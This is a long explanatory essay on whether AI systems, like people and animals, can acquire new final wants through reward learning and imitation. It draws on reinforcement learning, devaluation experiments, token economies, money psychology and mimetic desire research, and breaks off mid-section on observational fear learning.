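# Can AI systems acquire new wants by observing and imitating people?

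## What is a new want, as opposed to a new belief or a new means?

People acquire many of their wants after birth, often from the people around them. No infant wants money, a promotion or a win for the local hockey team. AI researchers train systems on records of human behaviour, on text that people wrote and on people's approval of what the systems produce, and they would like to know whether such a system can acquire wants that nobody intended to give it. The answer depends partly on experiments and partly on what counts as a want. A new want can resemble a new belief about how the world works, or a new means to something one already wants, so we need to tell the three apart.

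A girl from a village without shops moves to a town and learns that coins buy food. She already wanted to eat, so she has gained only a new belief. A nurse saves part of her wages every month to buy a house, and keeps doing so through a rent rise and a change of employer. She wants the money as a means, and if she inherited a house she would no longer have a reason to save for one. An old man keeps adding banknotes to a box under the floor. He knows he will never spend them, but he would be distraught to lose them. He wants the money for its own sake, so he is the only one of the three with a new final want.

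A want, as the word is used here, is a lasting disposition to steer towards an outcome, adapting to obstacles on the way. It doesn't imply feeling or consciousness. *Learning to Want*, a page from the website that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "want" in the same sense when describing AI. A final want is for something for its own sake, and an instrumental want is for something only because it leads to something else.

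Philosophers usually distinguish intrinsic from instrumental desires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) adds two complications that bear on the old man. First, a person can want the same thing both intrinsically and instrumentally. A father can want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Second, a person can want something because it is an instance of what he wants for its own sake. Somebody who wants to be civil, and therefore wants not to yell at a drunk under the window, doesn't see keeping quiet as a means to civility, because keeping quiet is itself the civil thing to do. The old man could want his box in this way, if he wants to be rich for its own sake. Or he could want it instrumentally after all, if it guards him against a poverty he still fears.

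There is little dispute that people acquire instrumental wants by concluding that one thing would help bring about another thing they want. New final wants are harder to explain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two proposals. Michael Smith holds that if people believe they would desire something were they rational, the belief tends to produce a final want for it, though such a want is hard to distinguish from an instance of a prior want to be rational. Timothy Schroeder's proposal requires no reasoning. A young child wants a dry bottom and a full stomach, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both. The child may notice the connection and want her there as a means. Even if it never notices, the learning that follows each satisfaction will tend to make it want her presence for its own sake. Computer scientists have a precise version of this kind of learning.

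### Reward, learned value and policy

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a system learns, through trial and error, which actions bring the most reward. The learner, or agent, is in some situation, called a state. When it acts, it receives a new state and a number, called the reward. Reward in this technical sense is the signal that strengthens or weakens behaviour, and it need not be pleasant. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, which assigns to each state an action or a probability for each available action.

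A good policy has to look further than the next reward, since a dull step may lead somewhere excellent. So many agents also estimate how much reward they can expect in total from each state onwards. This estimate is the learned value of the state. A standard rule for improving it is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, and s′ (read "s prime") is the state it has reached. V(s) and V(s′) are its current estimates for the two states, and r is the reward it received on the step between them. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward. The step size α (alpha), usually a small fraction, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the value of the step,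 judged by the reward and the new state, minus what the agent had expected.

For example, a driver leaving the office predicts that she will be home in thirty minutes. Five minutes later she reaches her car, sees that it is raining, and predicts another thirty-five. She is estimating minutes, where less is better, but the rule is the same. With γ at 1 and α at one half, the bracket comes to 5 + 35 − 30 = 10, so her estimate for "leaving the office" rises from 30 to 35. She has used a later guess to correct an earlier one before knowing when she will arrive.

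Over many repetitions, these corrections spread backwards from states that yield reward to the states that precede them. A state can therefore acquire a high learned value without yielding reward itself, which is how a coin can come to attract a creature that cannot eat it. But a learned value is a forecast, which does not guide behavior by itself. It contributes to a want when the policy acts on it and the agent heads for the coin by whatever route is open. That want is still instrumental if the coin's learned value falls once coins stop leading to reward.

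### Learning from examples and from text

Imitation learning needs no reward. Trainers record what people did in particular situations, and an algorithm adjusts the system until its choices match the recorded ones. A system trained this way on the nurse's bank transfers would also move money into savings every month. It is less clear whether it would do anything sensible after the bank closed her account, because the examples include her actions but not their purpose.

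Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of writing, much of which records people pursuing money, praise and rank. To predict such writing well, the model must track these pursuits in some form. Whether the model, or the character it presents, therefore has wants is a separate question.

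Post-training is the later training that turns a pretrained model into something like an assistant. Developers give the model examples of good answers to reproduce, which is imitation learning again. They also have people or other models rate its answers, and reinforce the kinds that get high ratings. For tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass tests, they can reinforce success directly. A single model may go through all of these, so current assistants are rarely trained only to predict text.

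### Four things called a hard-wired objective

A hard-wired objective is a goal or reward signal that evolution or a designer has set and that the system's own learning does not change. People use the phrase for at least four different things and can easily shift between them in an argument.

An innate drive is a reward signal built into an animal's brain, such as the signals for food, warmth or pain. It operates throughout life and varies with the condition of the body, so a meal is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one.

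In an artificial agent, a coded reward function plays a similar role. This code checks the environment and outputs the number r, for example one point whenever a battery gains charge. Unlike a drive, it may operate only during training. Developers can then remove it, and the trained policy still runs.

A training loss measures error, such as how low a probability a language model gave to the word that actually came next. The training algorithm uses the loss to adjust the model's parameters, but the model does not use the loss when it produces an output. Calling next-word prediction a language model's goal therefore describes how the model was trained, and leaves open what the model steers towards, if anything.

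In a planner, the written objective and the outcome the system steers towards are the same, at least while the planner works as intended. For example, a route-finding program reads its destination every time it computes a route, so if the user changes the destination, the route changes at once.

In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a robot's fixed and acquired goals. They use "desire" for a robot's internal representation of what its designers or users want from it. A desire that the designer hard-wires is a "need", such as having a sufficiently charged battery. A desire that the robot learns is a "mission", such as having fruits sorted into different containers. Some hard-wired criterion still has to guide the learning, for instance by driving the robot to interact with the user until it has encoded the user's purpose. They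 use "purpose-desire alignment problem" for the problem of ensuring that needs and missions match what people intended.

### Why a fixed reward does not fix the wants

The same reward function can produce agents with different wants. Suppose a robot receives reward only when its battery gains charge. It trains on a floor with tokens on it, and each token it picks up triggers a burst of charge from a wireless charger. A robot disposed to steer towards charge will collect tokens, and so will one disposed to steer towards tokens. Both earn the same reward, so the training algorithm cannot use reward to favour one over the other. Which disposition the robot acquires depends on other things, such as its initial parameters or the fact that its camera can see tokens but not charge. The difference will show only in a new building where charge comes from a wall socket and tokens no longer provide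 any.

The dispositions the robot acquires also depend on its surroundings. If the training building had contained sockets but no tokens, the robot would have acquired no disposition towards tokens, even with the same reward function. The reward does constrain the result, since a disposition that kept the battery flat would weaken during training, but it leaves much undetermined.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses human evolution to make a similar point. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants. It could in principle have given them a single overriding drive for descendants, with hot meals and sharp axes only as means. Instead it gave them a separate desire for hot meals, which served reproduction well enough until people grew clever enough to invent birth control. This is an argument by analogy, not an experiment.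 Selection also works on genes across generations, whereas a reward function acts within one agent's training, so selection is more like a training loss than an innate drive. Still, the example shows that a process can apply one criterion consistently for millions of years and produce creatures whose final wants are for other things.

### The devaluation test

A robot may end up steering for charge or for tokens, and an observer can find out which by using the devaluation test from animal psychology. The test removes what a thing leads to and checks whether the subject still pursues it. Experimenters disconnect the charger from the tokens, then hand the robot tokens in another room so it can learn that they no longer bring charge. Then they return the robot to the old floor and count how many tokens it collects.

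If the robot ignores the tokens from the first minute, it wanted them as a means, and it was planning, because it combined what it knew about the floor with what it had learned in the other room. An agent that acts only on stored values cannot do this. Suppose a rat has learned a maze with four goal boxes worth 4, 0, 2 and 3, where the route to the best box is left and then right. The experimenter then places the rat directly in that box, where it finds that the reward has dropped to 1. If the rat plans with a model of the maze, it will turn right twice on its next run and collect the 3. If it relies on stored values, it will still go left, and it must travel the old route, perhaps many times, before the values along the way fall. A robot that relies on stored values would likewise keep collecting tokens for a while, then slacken as they brought no charge. It also wanted the tokens as a means,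 but its stored values took time to change.

Suppose the robot does not slacken. It could have a final want for tokens, but it could also be acting from habit, responding to a familiar situation regardless of what the response leads to. Experiments on rats show how alike the two can look. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever and gave the rats free pellets followed by injections of a poison that causes nausea, until the rats refused the pellets. When the lever returned, it no longer delivered pellets, and these rats pressed it less from the start than rats that had not had the injections. A year later Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Putting rats off the pellets sharply reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but had little effect after 500, and if anything the rats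 with more training pressed more vigorously. Because those rats kept pressing for food they would no longer eat, their pressing was poor evidence that they wanted it.

The experimenters can distinguish a habit from a final want by changing the robot's situation. They can move the tokens behind a door, block the usual path, or offer a quicker method of getting tokens that the robot has never used. A habit will tend to break down because it depends on the old situation, but a robot with a final want for tokens will find the new way to get them.

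A subject may also persist because it has not learned of the change. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. Where the subject learns of the change can also matter. In *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020) studied rats that had begun to approach and handle a lever because it regularly preceded food, which makes the lever a fair counterpart to the robot's tokens. Making the food repellent changed how the rats behaved towards the lever, but the effect depended on the context in which the food was devalued, so finding no effect in a single context should not count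 for much.

Developers often stop an AI system's learning when they put it to use. A robot with frozen values may then collect tokens forever, because nothing can lower the value it places on them. If it also works around obstacles, it behaves like something with a final want for as long as it stays frozen. Only a test with learning switched on can show whether that want would survive further learning.

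### What philosophers take a desire to be

The test assumes that steering and adapting are what matter, which not every philosopher would accept. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, lists three main answers in the naturalistic literature to what desires essentially do: they lead to action, they involve pleasure, or they open us to reward-based learning. In the usual form of the first answer, which is the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, points out that such an account characterises desire by its role in combining with belief to produce action, not by any particular feeling. A machine could qualify if some part of it functions as belief, as an updatable map does for a robot. Dennis Stampe raised a well-known objection. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain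 way will make him double-fault may become disposed to serve that way, yet he has no desire to double-fault. A program with a bug that reliably produces some outcome is in a similar position, which is one reason to require adaptation to obstacles before speaking of a want.

*Machine wanting* (2013) argues that a pure-logic machine will never want anything, because wants are physical things or events and no chain of pure logic can end in one. It holds that goal-directed systems show persistence and plasticity because a larger field contains and directs a smaller entity that can stray and return. But it allows that the containment could be virtual, so standard computers might simulate want-driven behaviour, even if new hardware would do it better. The token-collecting robot therefore remains a possible case of machine wanting.

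Schroeder defends the third answer in his book *Three Faces of Desire*. He argues that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Desires normally affect action and pleasure too, but they don't have to, so a creature unable to move or feel could still have them. According to a critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a desire is intrinsic only if the representation can keep sending reward signals independently of its continued association with other things. Applied to the robot, this condition is close to the devaluation test, except that one would measure the learning signal instead of the collecting. On Schroeder's account, a machine whose learning has stopped for good would seem to have no desires, however persistently it pursued its targets. The reviewer objects that Schroeder has to treat the wish for food as a means to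 keeping the body's chemistry in balance, which is an odd thing to say about a hungry child who reaches for a roll.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson treat a desire as a state of the whole creature, not something to be found inside it. On this view, a creature has a desire if its behaviour shows enough of the usual pattern to justify an observer in interpreting it that way. A machine could meet this standard whatever its parts, but no single test would show that it did. An interpreter would look at what the robot does about tokens across many situations, and at whether its other behaviour fits. Because "enough" is vague, there may be no definite answer to whether a robot wants tokens if it walks round a closed door to reach one and then leaves the next lying in plain view.

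## How do people come to want money?

Philosophers and psychologists have long used the miser as an example of someone for whom a means has become an end. John Stuart Mill used the example in 1861 to defend his claim that people ultimately desire nothing but happiness. Some people desire virtue for its own sake, which seemed to contradict that claim. In *Of What Sort of Proof the Principle of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill replied that virtue begins as a means to happiness and can become part of it, as money does. He argued that money in itself is no more desirable than "glittering pebbles" and is worth only what it will buy, but that people come to desire it for itself because they associate it with the things it buys. Being rich then becomes part of what they count as being happy.

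Mill's claim that money can become part of happiness is hard to accept literally. By happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, and a coin cannot be part of a feeling. He may have meant only that having money gives the miser pleasure, but if the miser is after the pleasure, money is still a means, to pleasure instead of to the things it buys. The word "association" also leaves questions open, such as whether the desire would fade if money stopped buying anything.

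### Motives that outlive their origins

Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, called this kind of change "functional autonomy" and applied the idea more widely. He argued against psychologists who traced all adult motives back to a few inborn ones. William McDougall, for instance, derived a bric-a-brac collector's enthusiasm from the parental instinct. Allport agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but he held that they then become independent, and that any remaining tie is "historical, not functional". A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may become a wealthy banker and crave the sea more than ever. A miser may learn thrift in poverty and grow more miserly after the poverty ends.

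Allport backed these everyday cases with experiments. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often repeated it when they were full. Other rats kept to a long and difficult path for a time, although they had learned a short one to the same place. An experimenter put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on the ears of a third group. A month after the experiment began, these rats were still making a very large number of cleaning movements, although a microscope showed no trace of irritation. In each case the behaviour outlasted its first cause. But Adams's overtrained rats, which kept pressing a lever for food they would no longer eat, show that behaviour can persist without any want behind it. The studies of interrupted tasks that Allport cites come closer to showing a want, because people went back to their tasks despite considerable opposition. Unlike a miser's want for money, however,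 such a want ends when the task does.

McDougall had objected that if means turn into motives, the skills people practise most should motivate them most, yet people mostly walk, speak and dress for the sake of something else. Allport thought the objection sound enough to amend his theory. He now said that a skill motivates a person only while it is imperfect, so a learner is eager to drive, while an experienced driver just wants to get to work. Interests such as art and science last, on this view, because nobody ever completes them. Money fits the amendment fairly well, since there is no sum at which a person has finished getting rich. But collecting string has no end point either, and far fewer people devote their lives to it, so the lack of an end point doesn't by itself explain why so many people pursue money. The amendment also weakens Allport's own evidence, because a fed rat repeating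 a well-learned habit is a poor example of an imperfect skill.

Behaviourists had a different objection. They suspected that the original rewards were still having an effect that nobody had noticed. Allport reports and rejects one such account, in which an angler whose trips have always coincided with sun and a light wind feels like fishing whenever that weather returns. Fred Keller and William Schoenfeld took a similar line in their 1950 textbook *Principles of Psychology* (republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). Their students had raised the case of a mother who no longer feeds or comforts her grown child but still has a strong hold on him. Keller and Schoenfeld answered that if the mother is absent, there are no unrewarded meetings to weaken her hold, and if she is present, she often still provides a good dinner. They distrusted examples that summarise a whole life in a sentence.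 The same doubt applies to Allport's sailor and miser, whose histories nobody recorded.

### Chimpanzees that worked for poker chips

Researchers have recorded how some laboratory animals came to want tokens they could exchange for food. In the 1930s John Wolfe, a psychologist at Yale, taught six young chimpanzees to put a poker chip into a slot machine that delivered a grape. According to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of the work, the animals at first found the chips less interesting than toys. Once the chips bought grapes, three females that shared a cage scrambled for them and stole them from one another. Wolfe then gave the animals a second machine, which released a chip each time they lifted a weighted handle. They worked for chips as readily as for grapes. A male called Moos earned 185 chips within ten minutes by lifting an eighteen-pound handle.

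Wolfe also handed out brass slugs, which fitted the slot but bought nothing. At first the chimpanzees grabbed both slugs and chips. Within a few days they could tell them apart, and they did no work when the machine contained only slugs. According to Natural History, the three females never touched the slugs again, but Keller and Schoenfeld say the chimpanzees occasionally chose slugs, and attribute this to the slugs' resemblance to the chips.

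Delay affected the animals differently. Velt worked hard when he could spend each chip at once, but stopped when he had to hold his chips for an hour first. Moos and a female called Bimba would work for chips they could not spend until the next day. Keller and Schoenfeld report that the animals readily saved twenty or thirty tokens for later, though tokens they could exchange immediately motivated them somewhat more. In 1937 John Cowles confirmed many of Wolfe's observations and also found that chimpanzees could learn to tell colours, patterns and sizes apart when their only immediate reward was tokens, which they then exchanged for raisins in another room.

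Nearly everything in these experiments points to instrumental wants. Wolfe let three chimpanzees choose between tokens for peanuts and tokens for water after sixteen hours without food or sixteen hours without water. *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) reports that the animals generally took the kind that bought what they lacked. When Moos had no tokens, he nearly always lifted the handle at least a hundred times in ten minutes, but when Wolfe gave him thirty tokens beforehand, he lifted it thirteen times. The trade does not require much intelligence. B. F. Skinner recalled in *Cumulative Record* that he had trained a rat to do something similar, in answer to writers who thought the chimpanzees were using the tokens as symbols.

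The chimpanzees' indifference to the slugs shows that they could tell valuable tokens from worthless ones. But the slugs never had any value to lose, so this was not a devaluation test. It doesn't show how long the chimpanzees would have kept collecting the white chips if they could no longer exchange them for grapes.

A few observations of other species are harder to interpret. Trader, a capuchin monkey that bartered with zoo visitors for treats, later learned which colours of chip bought which foods. He sometimes handed over chips that bought bread, which he would not eat, or chips that bought nothing, usually just after a large helping of his favourite food. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* describes birds that pushed other objects through the mesh when they had no tokens. Some researchers have explained similar behaviour in ravens and capuchins as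 exchange for its own sake. The simpler explanation favoured in the crow study is that the birds had come to associate handing something over with food. If there is a final want in these cases, it is for trading rather than for the tokens.

### A token's value, step by step

The rule for updating learned values can be used to follow a token's rise and fall. Let the state be "holding a token", let each exchange bring one unit of food, so that r = 1, and let the episode end there, so that the next state has no value. With the step size α at 0.5, the rule becomes

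V ← V + 0.5(1 − V)

Each rewarded exchange moves the estimate halfway from its current value to 1. For a chimpanzee that has never used a token, the estimate starts at 0 and rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. If the machine then stops giving rewards, r = 0 and each failed exchange halves the estimate. It drops to 0.44, then 0.22, and is below 0.001 after ten failures.

Real animals show a similar levelling off. In an experiment that Keller and Schoenfeld describe, Bersh gave different groups of rats between 0 and 120 pairings of a light with a food pellet, and later used the light alone to reward them for pressing a bar. More pairings made the light a stronger reward, but only up to a point.

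The discount factor γ sets how much delay affects a token's value, just as α sets how much experience does. Suppose that γ is 0.9 per hour and that the animal has finished learning. A token it can exchange now is worth 1, one it must hold for an hour is worth 0.9, and one it must hold for ten hours is worth about 0.35. Velt behaved as though his γ were much lower than Moos's.

By this arithmetic, the miser's money should lose its value only if exchanges fail, and his never do. He doesn't take the notes in the box to a shop, so no shopkeeper refuses them, and he can still buy bread with the notes in his wallet. We can treat each day of hoarding as an unrewarded step from "holding a note" back to the same state, which makes the prediction error γV − V. With γ at 0.99 per day and α still at 0.5, a day of hoarding lowers the note's value by half a per cent, whereas a refusal would halve it. A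 hoard can therefore keep most of its learned value for a long time, which makes the miser's persistence less puzzling than Allport suggested.

The rule cannot produce a preference for money over the things it buys. The token's value rises towards 1, the value of the food, and never exceeds it. An agent with these values would give up the token whenever it was hungry and food was available, but a miser goes without and keeps his money. Association with food can explain how money comes to have value, but not why a miser won't spend it.

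### What keeps the miser from spending?

A hoarder may save money because he fears a disaster. Suppose a note buys one unit of food on an ordinary day, but there is a one in ten chance of a disaster in which it would buy twenty. Ignoring discounting, keeping the note is worth at least two units on average, twice what he would get by spending it today. This want is instrumental, and it should weaken if he were assured of food and shelter for life. Moos's thirteen lifts loosely fit this explanation, because having a reserve made him less eager for more. But many hoarders keep saving when they already seem to have all the reserve they could use.

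Money, unlike a chimpanzee's chip, can also buy almost anything. Skinner argued that a reward linked to many others should be stronger and more durable, because at any moment a person or animal is likely to want at least one of them. Suppose a pigeon is hungry half the time and thirsty the other half. A token for food is worth 1 when the pigeon is hungry and 0 when it is thirsty, an average of 0.5, while a token for either food or water is always worth 1.

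DeFulio and colleagues tested this with six pigeons, using small lamps as tokens. The birds pecked one key to light the lamps and another to start a period when they could exchange them. Green lamps could be exchanged for food, red lamps for water and white lamps for either. When the birds were short of water, they produced more white tokens than single-purpose ones. When the experimenters changed the number of pecks a token required, output of white and single-purpose tokens moved in opposite directions, as expected if each could substitute for the other. Earlier attempts to show such an effect in animals had found it weak and short-lived.

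These results help to explain why people's desire for money is so steady. A good meal removes the desire for bread but barely reduces the desire for money, because money buys so much else. This makes an instrumental want look like a final one. If a devaluation test removed only a banker's need for food, he would still go to work the next morning, and we might wrongly conclude that he wanted money for itself. The test has to devalue everything that money leads to, and the same is true for tests of AI agents that seek money. The pigeons' tokens always bought something, so the experiment doesn't show whether a link to many rewards would keep a token attractive after all those rewards were gone.

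Pairing tokens with rewards also doesn't seem to make the tokens more motivating than the rewards. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* summarises a 2023 study in which people with and without disabilities did increasing amounts of work for either tokens or the rewards linked to them. Tokens that the researchers had paired with rewards could motivate the participants, but less consistently than the rewards did.

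Habit is a more likely cause of some saving. A woman who has put aside part of her wages every month for forty years may keep doing so without thinking about what the money is for. But habit doesn't explain why a miser who hears that burglars are about will find a new hiding place for his money, or why he will be miserable if he loses it.

*Money as Tool, Money as Drug*, a 2006 paper by Stephen Lea and Paul Webley, distinguishes two kinds of explanation for why people want money. If money is a tool, people want it for what they can do with it, either because it has many uses or because they fear future need. A drug can set off the brain's reward signals without supplying the food or safety that normally accompanies them. If money is like a drug in this respect, getting or having it is rewarding in itself, whatever it buys.

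Even a tiny reward of this kind would be enough to make a miser. Suppose that looking over his notes brings him 0.02 units of reward a day, and that γ is again 0.99 per day. The value of keeping a note, V, then satisfies V = 0.02 + 0.99V, which gives V = 2. That is twice the value of the food he could buy with it. The calculation doesn't include anything the note could buy, so he would keep it even if the shops had closed for good. It also takes the standing reward as given, and any drug theory has to explain where that reward comes from.

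People may come to want money partly through admiration. The rich are often looked up to, and someone who has received a good deal of respect along with his money might come to find the money itself rewarding. This would explain a man who buys a large house on a main road better than one who hides his banknotes under the floor, unless the second man imagines what the neighbours would think if they knew. The desire for admiration may itself be learned, in which case association has to explain that desire as well.

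### Money and reputation in the brain

Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that money and admiration are related rewards. Most of the studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. They focus on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that is important in reward learning. The best-known comparison is by Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008). *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, a review, cites this work for the finding that gaining a good reputation raises activity in the striatum. It adds that Izuma and colleagues did not find the effect in people diagnosed with autism. *Effects of Direct Social Experience on Trust Decisions and Neural Reward Circuitry* lists approval with juice and money among the things the brain's reward circuitry responds to.

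Later studies have compared the two within the same people. In *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* (2013), participants played a card game for money and also saw words that they believed others had used to describe them. Large wins raised activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, more than small wins did. Participants' use of social media was predicted by how strongly one region there, the nucleus accumbens, responded to gains in their own reputation relative to gains in other people's. Häusler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Goal or Gold*, scanned soccer players and found a strong overlap between brain activity for scoring a goal and for winning money. The evidence on money has held up well. Ohnishi, Sugawara and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanisms underlying reward processing and social cognition*, repeated a standard money task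 with native Japanese speakers and again found ventral striatum activity both when participants expected money and when they received it, but they did not repeat the comparison with reputation.

Researchers sometimes conclude that the brain values everything in a "common currency". *Upward and downward comparisons across monetary and status domains* (2020) tested this idea by pooling imaging studies in which people compared their money or status with someone else's. The patterns of brain activity did not fully match. In one contrast, money was associated with more activity in the insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, while status was associated with more in an orbitofrontal region and the posterior cingulate. Even where the maps overlap, each point covers many neurons, so different neurons may respond to money and praise.

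Overlap would not settle the dispute between the tool and drug theories in any case. If the striatum responds to whatever a person has learned to value, it should respond to money on either theory, just as it would presumably have responded to a white poker chip in Moos. The theories make different predictions about money that can no longer buy anything. An experimenter could pay people in a currency they had used for years, convince them that no one would ever accept it again, and see whether the striatum still responded when they won some and whether they still worked to get more.

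## How do people learn wants by watching others?

John Wolfe's chimpanzees worked for poker chips because they could exchange them for grapes, but young children will work for plastic discs they can't exchange for anything, once they have seen other children get them. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) describe an experiment in which children aged three to five received a disc after each correct response. At first the discs did not affect their performance. The children then watched peers receive discs while working on a task, but could not see what the peers did to earn them. On the children's next task, the discs improved their performance.

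Rigoli and Lennon think the children inferred that their peers were trying to get the discs, and then adopted that aim. But a child might instead have concluded that adults give discs to children who do well. She would then have learned a fact about discs, and would be working for success or the adults' approval, which she may already have wanted.

### What an observer can take from a model

Suppose a girl watches her older brother, whom psychologists would call the model, work on his stamp collection. She may copy an action, such as picking up stamps with tweezers. She may learn what an action does, such as that soaking an envelope in warm water loosens its stamp. She may adopt his goal of completing the Swiss set. Or she may come to care more about stamps, so that she stops at a shop window she used to walk past. Only the last two could be new wants, and even the adopted goal would be instrumental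 if she pursued it just to please her brother.

Copied behaviour alone rarely shows why the observer copied it. *Chameleons and copycats* (2008), a news report on a consumer study, describes people who watched someone eat either goldfish crackers or animal crackers and then tended to eat the same kind. They may have copied the movement, decided that the crackers must be good, or begun to find them more attractive. One useful check is whether the behaviour continues when there is no one to copy. For example, a pigeon can learn to peck whenever it sees other pigeons pecking, because it often finds food when it does. *Social learning through associative processes* points out that the sight of the others triggers this kind of response, so it will not occur when the bird is alone.

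Working out someone's goal is also different from adopting it. Nicholson, Roser and Bach (2017), in *Understanding the Goals of Everyday Instrumental Actions*, scanned people's brains as they watched sequences of everyday actions, and concluded that observers grasp a goal mainly from the objects involved and less from the movements. The girl can see the stamps and the album and know what her brother is doing without wanting any stamps herself.

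### Girard's mimetic desire

The French theorist René Girard thought that people learn their desires by imitating others, whom he called models. According to *Virtuous organizations*, a paper on consumption and climate change, he distinguished these desires from needs and appetites, such as those for food and shelter, which he considered natural. If the imitator and the model both want an object that only one can have, they become rivals and increasingly fight over prestige rather than the object. The neuroscientist Gallese (2009) accepts that imitation can lead to violence, but argues that it also lets people identify with one another and underlies much of the creativity in human thought.

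Girard's theory cannot explain all new wants. If the girl wants stamps because her brother does, and he wants them because a schoolfriend does, the first person in the chain must have come to want them in another way, perhaps by associating them with things he already enjoyed. Most experiments test the narrower claim that people want a thing more because they see someone else pursue it, which is what psychologists usually mean by "mimetic desire".

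A few economists have also studied the rivalry. In *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2020) propose that the more others want an object but cannot have it, the more people value it. In their experiments, demand for a good rose substantially when the rules explicitly barred others from buying the same kind of good. In auctions, the extra demand disappeared when bidders knew that the people shut out had little desire for the good, which rules out scarcity alone as the cause. But buyers who enjoy having what others lack may want that superiority more than they want the good itself.

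### Objects that someone reaches for

*Your goal is mine* (Lebreton, Kawa and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known test of the narrower claim. Participants watched short videos of foods, toys, clothes and tools, and rated how desirable each object was. Every object came in two colours. One video might show a person reaching for a green sweet, while its partner showed a sweet of another colour lying still, moving by itself, or lying near someone who ignored it. Other participants saw the colours swapped, so a general fondness for green could not explain the result. The videos never showed the person's face, so participants could not pick up a preference from a smile.

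People rated an object higher after watching a video of someone reaching for it. This effect appeared in five separate groups, 116 people in all, one of which had brain scans. Watching the reaching engaged parietal and frontal areas that are also active when people perform such actions themselves, often called the mirror neuron system. The ratings correlated with activity in the ventral striatum and prefrontal cortex, which take part in valuing things. The more strongly the mirror neuron system appeared to influence these valuation areas in a participant's scan, the more the videos affected that participant's ratings.

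Scientific American's *You want that?* notes that such scans do not prove what either network contributes, since researchers cannot remove a volunteer's parietal lobule and repeat the videos. In *Modulating Mimetic Preference with Theta Burst Stimulation of the Inferior Parietal Cortex*, Ticini, Urgesi and Kotz (2017) instead gave twelve volunteers forty seconds of magnetic pulses over the left inferior parietal lobule, which usually dampens activity for at least 45 minutes. If this area helps turn the sight of reaching into a preference, the pulses should weaken that preference.

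On a ten-point scale, the advantage of tools that someone reached for instead rose from 0.44 points without stimulation to 0.68 after it, while the advantage for other objects hardly changed. An unexpected result in one category of object, from twelve people, is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. The volunteers also knew when they were receiving pulses, because the researchers did not hold the coil to their heads in the comparison session. The study replicates the basic effect, which appeared for both kinds of object in both sessions, but it adds little to Lebreton and colleagues' evidence on the causal question.

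Forgeot d'Arc, Vinckier and colleagues (2016), in *Mimetic desire in autism spectrum disorder*, showed the videos to 20 autistic adults and 19 non-autistic adults and found almost the same average effect in both groups. They had expected a weaker effect in autistic people, since people might copy wants because they care what others think or enjoy their company. The autistic participants did report less pleasure in social life, but this did not predict how far a person's ratings followed the videos, either in the whole sample or within the autistic group.

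The researchers calculate that it would take more than 20,000 people per group to detect a difference, but this assumes that the true difference is as tiny as the one they observed. With about 20 people in each group, the data are compatible with a difference as large as the effect itself. The effect was also small. In the 2012 study, its average was about equal to its standard deviation across participants. Here it was less than half the standard deviation, even though the researchers used only the 60 pairs of objects that had worked best before. It passed the usual threshold of significance in each group only because they used one-sided tests, which they justified by the earlier results. All but two of the participants were men.

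The one being watched need not be human. In *Grasp and remember* (2024), Kafkas, Rowland and colleagues had 74 psychology students rate everyday objects online from 0 to 100. Some students saw a human hand grasp half of the objects, and others saw a robotic hand do so. Grasped objects averaged 48 and untouched ones 45.7, a difference that only just reached significance. The abstract says that human actions enhanced preference more than robotic ones, but the difference between the hands was not significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. The untouched objects also never moved or appeared on screen with a hand, so movement may have made the grasped objects more interesting, whether or not the students saw the hand as pursuing a goal.

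None of these participants had to pay for an object, work for it or give up something else to get it. They rated it seconds after the video, and no one asked them again a week later. A small rise in ratings shows that they valued the object more, but it is far from enough to show that they acquired a new want.

### Fears and foods

Learning by observation can last for months. In the 1980s Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues had young laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys, which were not afraid of snakes, watch wild-raised monkeys react with terror to real and toy snakes. Most of the observers soon became intensely afraid of snakes and were still afraid three months later. In a later experiment Cook and Mineka edited videotapes so that a monkey seemed to show the same terror at either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys who watched the tapes learned to fear the snake but not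 the flowers, so what an animal learns by watching depends partly on what it is ready to learn.

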